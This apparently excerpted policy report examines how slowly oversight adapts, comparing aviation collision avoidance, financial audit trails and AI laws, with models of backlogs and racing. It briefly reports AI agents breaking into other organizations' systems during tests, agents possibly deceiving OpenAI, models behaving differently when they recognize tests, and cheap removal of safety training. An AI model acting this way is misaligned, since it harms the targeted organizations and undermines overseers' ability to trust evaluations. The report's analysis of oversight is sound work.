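On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The collision made the problem obvious immediately. Air traffic controllers could not see most aircraft en route, because only 2 of the country's 20 en-route control centers had radar in 1955, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, a 1989 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The airlines began work on a device that would warn crews directly if controllers failed to keep their planes apart.

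Finding a design that worked for collision-avoidance equipment took 25 years. An FAA booklet explains why early designs failed. Engineers first tried to detect other aircraft without any cooperation from them. But if both crews climb to avoid each other, they may still collide, so the two devices need a reliable radio link to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. Devices from around 1970 worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would raise so many false alarms near busy airports that crews would stop trusting them. The devices also gave no protection against aircraft without the same equipment.

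The eventual solution used transponders, radios that most aircraft already carried to answer radar on the ground. A computer on one aircraft questions the transponders of those nearby and estimates the time left before they meet:

time = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 20 seconds. At 150 knots they would take two minutes, so a warning based on time raises fewer false alarms than one based on distance.

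Engineers first demonstrated the idea in 1974, but their version caused too much radio interference in dense traffic. In 1978 a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, and the FAA stepped up its work. In June 1981 it chose an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

Deciding to require TCAS took another six and a half years. Piedmont Airlines tried a prototype on scheduled flights in 1982, with the display hidden from the pilots. In August 1986 a light aircraft struck an airliner over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The FAA proposed a rule a year later, and in December 1987 Congress passed a law requiring the agency to issue one. The light aircraft had not been transmitting its altitude, so TCAS could have warned the airliner's crew about it but not told them whether to climb or descend. The 1987 law also led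 to a rule requiring aircraft near busy airports to transmit their altitude.

Congress gave the FAA 18 months to certify collision avoidance equipment and airlines another 30 months to install it. In its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the FAA said it had told Congress that the first deadline was extremely difficult because each manufacturer's design needed separate approval for each type of aircraft. Half of the 70 people and organizations that commented on the proposal worried about the timetable, and 12 asked for four to seven years. The FAA answered that it could not go beyond the date in the law. Only Congress could change that date, and it moved the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993.

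The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but the system still needed fixing. In July 2002 two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. A near collision in Japan the year before had shown a similar problem. The revised standard, which allows TCAS to reverse its advice in more such cases, came out in June 2008, almost six years after the crash.

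Regulators have gone 18 years without deciding whether to require a newer collision warning. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to carry the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the crew (ADS-B In). The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, has called for ADS-B In since 2008. It named the FAA's failure to act on the NTSB's earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause of the 2025 collision near Washington.

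The board issued 50 recommendations after that collision. Six months later its chairwoman publicly complained about those still open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). On November 17, 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They had not settled what to require of military aircraft, although an Army helicopter was involved in the collision.

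### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the flash crash, regulators had no single record of trading. The Consolidated Audit Trail was meant to provide one by tracking every order across all US stock and options markets, from its origin to its execution or cancellation. The SEC proposed it on May 26, 2010, only 20 days after the crash, which suggests that its staff had begun work before the crash.

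The rest took 14 years, as the dates in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) show:

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | May 2010 | – |
| SEC adopts the rule | July 2012 | 26 months |
| SEC approves the exchanges' plan | November 2016 | 52 months |
| Exchanges report that the system is complete | July 2024 | 92 months |

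Deciding what to do took two years, and planning and building the system took the other twelve. The SEC's rule required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to design, run and pay for it jointly, although they compete with one another and regulators would be its main users. They missed their first deadline for reporting data in 2017 and replaced the contractor in 2019. By September 2021, before the system was complete, it was reliable enough for the brokers' self-regulatory body to shut down an older and narrower audit trail.

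Trading meanwhile outgrew the plan. Planners in 2016 expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but by 2024 the system was receiving 154 trillion. The options markets produced 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025, doubling about every 20 months. The SEC had estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget is still about $156 million.

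The exchanges and brokers then fought over costs that the original plan had expected them to share. A funding order that the SEC approved in 2023 let the exchanges pass their entire share on to the brokers (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). Brokers sued, and in July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down the order as arbitrary but left the audit trail itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC issued a new funding order on March 16, 2026, and a challenge reached the same court eight days later.

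Privacy objections have also reduced what the trail contains. One industry group's president called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC later let the exchanges remove investors' names, addresses and years of birth, so regulators who want to know who placed an order have to ask brokers through an older system.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal its 2012 rule and run the Consolidated Audit Trail directly, with money from Congress (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The SEC would take control from 29 exchanges and associations, and the public can comment until January 25, 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Funding from Congress would end the dispute over who pays, but a future Congress could shut the system down by refusing to fund it.

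### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added rules for the models behind such products. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

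The EU took three years to adopt the high-risk duties, which require companies to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The amendment took effect about eight months later, on July 27, 2026, and moved the duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

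California acted sooner but required less. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The law took effect in January 2026. Large developers of frontier models, which the law identifies partly by the computing power used in training, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

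*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers face a version of Collingridge's dilemma, so the law requires companies to produce evidence about the risks. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and the state gains some power to check their claims.

Much of this still depends on how officials carry it out. Ziosi and colleagues list open questions about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incoming incident reports. They also say California must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it would probably count only if officials decided the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greatly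 increased risk of catastrophe.

New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. The law is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also adopted a framework modeled on California's.

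### How the cases compare

| Remedy | Starting point | Decision | In effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in volatile US stocks | Flash crash, May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | March 2019 | March 2019 | 4½ months |
| New York's RAISE Act | First bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 (due) | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | First bill (SB 1047), February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
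| EU high-risk AI duties | Proposal, April 2021 | Mid-2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 (due) | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Flash crash, May 2010 | July 2012 | July 2024 | 14 years |
| ADS-B In | First call by the NTSB, 2008 | None yet | – | 18 years so far |
| TCAS | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | December 1987 | December 1993 | 37½ years |

No single accident marks the first warning for the AI laws, so their lags start at the first proposal, which understates them relative to the others. The lags end when the laws' duties take effect, whether or not those duties work. The American state laws have short lags partly because they mostly require documents, which a company can write in a few months.

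### What a delay means when capability doubles

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during the lag is

capability at remedy ÷ capability at first warning = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about 10-fold (2^3.33) during a 12-month lag in oversight and about 100-fold during a 24-month lag. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025, it would have grown about 3-fold and 11-fold over the same lags. An overseer who takes two years to adapt would therefore fall much further behind at the current rate than at the earlier one.

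The stages of the lag add together, so the growth during each one multiplies. Suppose noticing a problem takes 1 month, diagnosing it 3, deciding on a remedy 8 and putting the remedy into effect 12. Halving the time for noticing would cut the horizon's growth over the whole lag from about 100-fold to 92-fold, while halving the time for putting the remedy into effect would cut it to 32-fold. To keep the horizon from more than doubling before a remedy works, an overseer would have to complete all four stages within 3.6 months.

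The EU postponed its high-risk duties by at least 16 months. If the recent trend continued, capability would increase about 22-fold in 16 months. The same formula gives an increase of more than 100 trillion-fold over the 14 years of the audit trail, but that is too long a period for extrapolating from a recent trend.

These ratios describe the length of tasks that models can complete, and danger does not necessarily grow in proportion. A program that ranks job applicants can treat them unfairly whether the best models handle one-hour tasks or hundred-hour ones, so the 22-fold figure is a poor measure of the harm from postponing the EU's hiring rules. Other dangers can arrive suddenly. An agent that can complete only nine of the ten steps of a break-in steals nothing, but a small improvement may let it complete the last one. The harm also depends on how many agents people run, what those agents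 can access, and whether defenders use equally capable models.

The formula is more useful for judging how out of date a warning will be. A rule that makes companies keep records of what their agents do should work about as well after a tenfold increase, but a safety test built from tasks that take a person eight hours probably won't, because by then the best models may complete nearly all of them. Some failures have little to do with growth. In the six weeks between OpenAI's warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face, the horizon would have grown by only about 30%, so the warning was still accurate.

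### What shortens the lag

The flash crash led to both the fastest remedy in the table and one of the slowest, so the size of the shock can't explain the difference. Each exchange only had to change its own software to pause trading, and the pauses protected its business. The exchanges and their brokers had to build the audit trail together, and it mainly helped regulators. Similarly, after the 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA could restrict a helicopter route by itself, whereas a rule on ADS-B In would make thousands of aircraft owners buy equipment.

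In these cases, six conditions seem to help oversight adapt faster: failures that people can see and trace to a cause, operators who lose money when failures happen, few points of control, existing legal powers, expert staff, and funding. Each condition mainly shortens one or two parts of the lag, so for each there is also a case where it was present but something else caused a delay. These are a few well-documented cases, not a representative sample, so they can suggest which conditions help but can't show how much each one matters.

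People notice visible failures almost instantly, and such failures put pressure on decision-makers. But only the Cerritos collision led to a law, even though the 1978 San Diego collision killed more people. Piedmont had tested a working device by the time of Cerritos, whereas in 1978 Congress would have had no such device to require. A disaster therefore seems to speed up a decision mostly when the problem has already been diagnosed. Even that may not be enough, since ADS-B In has existed for years and the 2025 collision was highly visible.

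The airlines had more to lose from a collision than almost anyone, and they started the search for a remedy in 1956, but they were also among those who wanted more time in 1987. An airline is certain to pay for any new equipment it installs, but it will almost certainly not have a collision in any one year. Operators respond faster when losses are frequent, as American shops did when they began to bear the cost of counterfeit cards.

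When one organization controls whether a remedy is adopted, it can impose the remedy quickly or delay it for everyone. Google could require public logs for web certificates because certificate authorities have little to sell if Chrome rejects their certificates. The FAA has similar power over aircraft equipment but has not required ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft. Congress may now replace the FAA's judgment with its own, but the effect would depend on the law's terms. The NTSB objected that an earlier House bill required equipment "capable" of receiving the broadcasts without requiring that it work in flight. The bill also left much of the rule to a committee that included the industry.

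#### Old powers and new companies

Using existing legal powers saves an overseer most of the time that a new law would take. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under a standard that Congress wrote in 1938. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had used this power to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had opened that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency could therefore demand the companies' internal records within months of the summer's break-ins, without waiting for a legislature to define a frontier model.

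But a subpoena only helps with noticing and diagnosing a problem. The FTC took 16 months to investigate Facebook over the misuse of its users' data and reach a settlement, in July 2019. That is fast for a case of this size, but at the current doubling time, the time horizon would grow 22-fold over the same period. The FTC could impose the $5 billion penalty because Facebook had violated an earlier order. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision left it with fewer ways to get money back for victims.

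The wording of existing laws may also fit new cases badly. The FTC can punish a company that misleads customers about its safeguards, but an AI agent that breaks into another company has not obviously deceived a consumer. An agency may also have ample power and hesitate to use it, as the FAA did for more than four months after the first 737 MAX crash.

#### Staff and money

Expert staff do the most to shorten diagnosis. Collision avoidance needed engineers who understood radio interference, and the FAA got them partly by hiring MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, two nonprofit research centers. States will have to compete with AI companies for people with similar technical expertise. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. But a slow procedure can still hold up experts' findings, as it did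 after examiners identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank.

Funding is the hardest condition to test, because overseers who lack it often never start. The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee speed. Its costs rose to more than four times the estimate, and the dispute over who should pay continued after the system was built. A smaller budget from an undisputed source might have worked better.

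### Whether slowness is a safeguard

Some delay is deliberate. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, written for actuaries, gives two reasons why regulators wait. They have to balance protection against the benefits of a technology, which are unclear at first, and they need evidence that the technology will last, since many inventions disappear before anyone has to regulate them. A rule written too early can be too strict, too lenient or aimed at the wrong thing.

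TCAS is an example of useful delay. If Congress had required one of the devices available in 1970, airlines would have spent heavily on equipment that crews learned to ignore. The long rulemaking process also improved the rule. The FAA first planned to require full TCAS on airliners with 20 to 30 seats. After reading the comments, it required a simpler version instead and allowed an extra year because nobody had built one yet. Meanwhile, better radar and control procedures were already protecting the public by keeping aircraft apart. The 1989 congressional study found that no two airliners under full air traffic control had collided since 1965.

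The delay also did harm. The collisions over San Diego and Cerritos killed 226 people after engineers had demonstrated the basic idea of a collision-avoidance system. Some of those deaths were probably unavoidable, because the early version still had an interference problem and one of the aircraft at Cerritos wasn't transmitting its altitude.

Waiting worked because the problem hardly changed. Two aircraft on a collision course in 1993 posed much the same danger as in 1956, so a diagnosis from the 1970s was still correct when the equipment arrived. Options trading changed faster, and the audit trail's designers planned for a tenth of the data they eventually received. Margan doubts that regulators can safely wait for AI to mature, because by the time a rule takes effect, it may apply to a technology people no longer use.

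Some parts of the lag are also easier to defend than others. Taking more time to diagnose a problem or decide on a remedy can produce a better rule. But when an overseer is slow to notice a problem, or an agreed remedy takes years to install, it is hard to see who benefits except the operators who put off paying for it. On that view, the two years the SEC spent on its rule may have been justified, but most of the twelve years that followed were not.

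### Standards without the force of law

Overseers can also decide faster by using soft law, such as guidelines and voluntary standards, instead of binding law. Gary Marchant prefers this approach for fast-moving technologies and cites his experience with nanotechnology. Around 2006, some people told him that only binding law could govern it, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology. Marchant argues that soft law is easier to try out and abandon, and can apply across borders. Governments see these advantages too, and they lead more soft-law programs than any other kind of body.

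His own evidence shows that the main weakness of soft law is enforcement. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, he collected 634 soft-law programs for AI from around the world and checked them against more than 100 criteria. About two thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. He thinks the most effective programs have legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. For example, leading scientific journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. No law requires this, but scientists' careers depend on publishing.

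Marchant also concedes that AI is a difficult case. Companies follow a standard more readily when it makes their products work together than when it reduces their profits. The White House accord of September 2026 is a test of this. Six companies agreed to it far faster than Congress could have passed a law, but it has no equivalent of the journals, because a company that ignored it would not lose access to anything it needs.

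Aviation combines the two approaches. Congress and the FAA require collision-avoidance equipment, but a committee of government and industry experts drafts the technical standard and can revise it without a new law. Airlines began installing one improved version voluntarily in 1999. Revision was not always quick, however, and took six years after the Überlingen collision. SB 53 similarly lets each company rewrite its safety framework as its models change, while the state can penalize a company for not following the framework it published.

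Even a voluntary promise can become enforceable. In 1998 no general US law required websites to publish a privacy policy, but GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, had published one. The FTC charged that the company had misled users about what it did with their information, and the company settled. The FTC could act against false public promises about AI safety in the same way, without a new statute, but companies' lawyers might respond by making the promises vaguer.

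## How rapid growth across many actors can outrun oversight

Overseers usually deal with several problems at once. The FAA, for example, had to check airlines, pilots and new aircraft while it was choosing a collision-avoidance system. When the number of companies and products grows quickly, an agency with sound rules can still fail in four ways. It may receive more cases than it can review, or miss the one careless company among many. Risky activity may move to places its rules don't cover, and rivals may drop precautions to keep up with each other.

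### More cases than an agency can review

Suppose an agency can complete 10 safety reviews a month. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the simplest model of a queue gives the average number of months from a request to a finished review as

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per month. With 5 requests a month, this comes to 0.2 months, or about six days. With 9 it is a month, and with 9.9 it is 10 months. An agency that is busy 90% of the time may look efficient to the politicians who fund it, but a 10% rise in requests makes applicants wait ten times as long. A quiet week in March doesn't help with the cases that arrive in a busy week in April, and at 9.9 requests a month few quiet weeks remain in which to catch up.

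Now suppose requests start at 5 a month and double every year, while hiring raises capacity by 20% a year. Requests overtake capacity after about 16 months, and the backlog then grows without limit. One year after the crossover it has grown by about 50 reviews, or three and a half months' work, and after two years by about 290 reviews, or 16 months' work. Doubling the staff at the start would delay the crossover by only another 16 months, because requests would still grow faster than capacity.

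Real agencies rarely let a waiting list grow like this. They shorten their reviews, check a sample or turn cases away. METR already doesn't promise to evaluate every notable model. Overload often leads to fewer or less thorough checks, which outsiders notice less easily than a queue.

AI auditors are short of methods and people. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, so each team must spend time developing its own. If an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, as Maurice Chiodo argues, the number of auditors has to grow as fast as the number of developers. Both groups recruit from the same small pool. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so auditors can't save time by relying on a short, standard test.

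Government testers have had similar trouble. In 2023, the physicist Jake Taylor helped set up the US testing body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he writes that its "small, excellent team" had neither the money nor the access to work inside the AI laboratories, and that this has not changed. Most testing still happens at the end of development, on models that come out about every six months. Taylor is not neutral, since he now runs an AI company and wants Congress to pay for embedded teams, but he is also admitting a mistake of his own.

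Congress allowed the testing body up to $10 million for 2024. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $10 million would last a little over two hours. The comparison is crude, because testing a model costs far less than building it and serving millions of customers. But whether a testing backlog grows depends on how fast the work and the budget each grow, and government budgets seldom quadruple every year.

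Oversight capacity can keep up where results are easy to check. Taylor gives the example of mathematics, where an OpenAI model solved ten open problems this summer and supplied proofs that anyone can download and verify by computer in minutes. More proofs require more computer time but hardly any more reviewers. Taylor says that engineering, biotechnology and defense lag behind mathematics in how easily results can be checked.

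### The outages of November 2026

The people who maintain software are also overseers of a kind, and AI tools have added to their work by finding security flaws. Each flaw needs a patch, which every organization that uses the software should install before attackers exploit the flaw. A careful team tests a patch before installing it. A team with too many patches has to either delay installing them, which leaves it open to attack for longer, or test them less, which makes it more likely that a patch will break something.

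Between November 11 and 17, 2026, a string of outages made many people wonder whether systems were failing everywhere. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email failed worldwide, a fault in the FAA's network stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures.

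Officials have blamed hurried patching for only one of these outages, the one at the NSA. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" after the patching that followed. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

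The cluster is therefore weak evidence that AI has overloaded the people who maintain software. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports stronger evidence that the specialists whom companies call after a break-in had so much work that they were turning clients away. Patches also kept coming. On the day the NSA's network went down, US cyber authorities urged everyone to fix a new flaw in Java, another widely used language, after a startup had used AI to help find a bug there.

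### The least careful company

An agency with enough reviewers may still have too many companies to keep safe. If each of n companies has a chance p of a grave failure in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each company independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one company fails is about 10% with 5 companies and 64% with 50. To bring the risk from 50 companies down to the level of 5, an overseer would have to cut each company's risk tenfold, to 0.2%.

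The chance that at least one company fails depends more on the riskiest company than on the average one. Suppose 49 companies each have a 0.1% risk of failure and the last has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one failure is about 24%. Eliminating the risk at all 49 careful companies would lower it only to 20%, while halving the careless company's risk would lower it to 14%. This favors sending inspectors to the likely worst offender, as the regulator in Gujarat did, but only if the overseer can tell which company that is. Voluntary schemes tend to miss the worst offenders because careful companies are the most likely to join.

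The formula overstates the chance of a bad year when companies share a cause of failure, as four AI developers did when one contractor's test environments left an internet connection open. In the extreme case, 50 companies with one shared weakness would have a bad year no more often than a single company, but in that year all 50 would fail together.

How much one firm's failure affects others depends on the technology. Other airlines can keep flying after one crashes a plane, but one financial firm's losses can spread. Money market funds take cash from investors, lend it for short periods and aim to keep each share worth a dollar. In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund had a little over 1% of its assets in the debt of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. When Lehman went bankrupt, the fund's shares fell to 97 cents. Investors then withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar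 funds, including many that had lent Lehman nothing, until the US Treasury guaranteed the funds' shares.

### Shadow banking

Like banks, money market funds took in cash that people could withdraw at any time and lent it out. But they were outside banking's regulatory perimeter, the boundary between the activities a rule covers and those it doesn't, so they had no deposit insurance and did not have to hold capital as banks do. Economists call this kind of activity shadow banking. By 2007, it was larger than ordinary banking in the United States by most measures.

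A bank could greatly reduce the shareholders' money it needed by moving loans outside the regulatory perimeter. Under the international rules of the time, a bank generally had to fund 8% of a business loan with its shareholders' money, so that they would bear the first losses. For $100 million of loans, that meant $8 million. The bank could instead put the loans in a separate company, which borrowed for a few weeks at a time from money market funds and other investors, and promise to step in if those investors stopped lending. From 2004, US regulators counted only a tenth of the amount promised, so the bank needed $0.8 million.

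The loans no longer appeared in the bank's accounts, but the bank still bore the risk. The market for this short-term debt roughly doubled between 2004 and 2007, to over $1 trillion, before investors began refusing to renew it. The economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez showed in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that most of the losses fell on the banks that had made the promises, while outside investors lost little.

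Regulation was only one cause of shadow banking. Large companies also wanted somewhere to keep cash that exceeded the deposit insurance limit. Still, a stricter rule can backfire. Raising the capital requirement from 8% to 12% would have made each bank safer on the loans it kept. But moving the next $100 million in loans off its books would then have saved the bank $10.8 million in capital instead of $7.2 million, if the promise still counted for a tenth.

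### Computing-power thresholds

AI laws have a perimeter too, and legislators have mostly drawn it by the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words the model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

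In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) how little computing the company's models had needed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

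A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still within SB 53, which covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold. But the law's duties to report on new models and serious incidents concern only models above it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). (The attack probably didn't meet SB 53's definition of a critical incident either.)

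Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as self-serving. But the lower threshold would not work for long. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a threshold ten times lower would capture that level for only about 25 months longer. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the extension would be 12 months.

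A lower threshold also brings in more cases. Suppose the agency that can complete 10 reviews a month now gets 6 requests a month and takes an average of a quarter of a month to finish each. If the new threshold adds 3.5 requests a month, that average rises to two months. McCandlish also wants rules to depend partly on what a model can do and how much it speeds up research. Such rules would go out of date more slowly, but someone has to test each model to know whether they apply.

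Open-weight models create a different gap. A threshold covers the company that trains such a model, but once the company publishes it, anyone with suitable computers can run it. In the formula for the least careful company, n then becomes the number of people who use the model, which may be many thousands. Users can also modify the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using far too little computing to reach any computing threshold.

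Publishing a model's weights also helps oversight, because outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by months, so overseers can see a dangerous capability in closed models before it appears in open ones. That gives them enough time to warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but not enough to pass a law.

### Racing

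Competition can also weaken precautions that no rule requires. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. They published the model as a report and then, in 2016, as a journal article. It makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
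- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

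The teams settle at an equilibrium, where none of them would gain by changing its safety level alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and beating a safe rival is worth s × e to it. It also runs the extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

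s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The safety level is capped at 1. With μ and e both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Corner-cutting helps a lot (μ = 1, e = 1): 2 teams | 5 teams | Skill matters more (μ = 5, e = 0.5): 2 teams | 5 teams |
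|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

The exception is in the middle row. When teams know only their own capability, and skill matters a lot, only weak teams skimp on safety. The best of five teams is seldom weak, so adding teams makes the winner safer. When every team's capability is public, the leader has room to take precautions if the second team is far behind, but with more teams the second is usually closer.

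The table also shows that the teams are safest when they know least. This is awkward for overseers, who want developers to publish how capable their models are. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement, so it would not necessarily be better. Reporting capabilities only to an overseer might avoid both problems, but the model does not include an overseer.

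The model also simplifies in other ways that matter: teams choose their level of safety once, there is a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the summer of 2026, however, several developers' AI models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, before any developer had won the race. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company will slow down because its customers, insurers or staff object. It does show that racing gets worse when cutting corners brings a large reward, when rivals are hostile to each other and, in most conditions, when there are more of them, but its percentages are not forecasts.

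### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these pressures grow if AI helps build better AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 12% of its AI research and development computing for AI-driven research and about 6% for safety work. One week at one company doesn't show a trend. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly get bigger. Computing thresholds would then miss more and more of that progress.

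Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, has already sped up sharply. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. Radar Digital reports that measures of what finished models can do have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

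The speed-up matters most if each gain in capability makes the next one come faster. Suppose capability takes 10 months to double, and each doubling after that takes 20% less time than the last. If an overseer needs two years to respond to a problem, capability would double about three times during its first response and more than eleven times during its next. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, capability would double about twice during the first response and about one and a half times during the next.

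Nobody knows which of these is closer to what will happen. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason to doubt such an explosion. Some new methods help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Past progress may therefore have depended partly on companies buying more chips, in which case AI that improved only the software would get less out of each new idea. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, but his view rests on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

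### The case that oversight can cope

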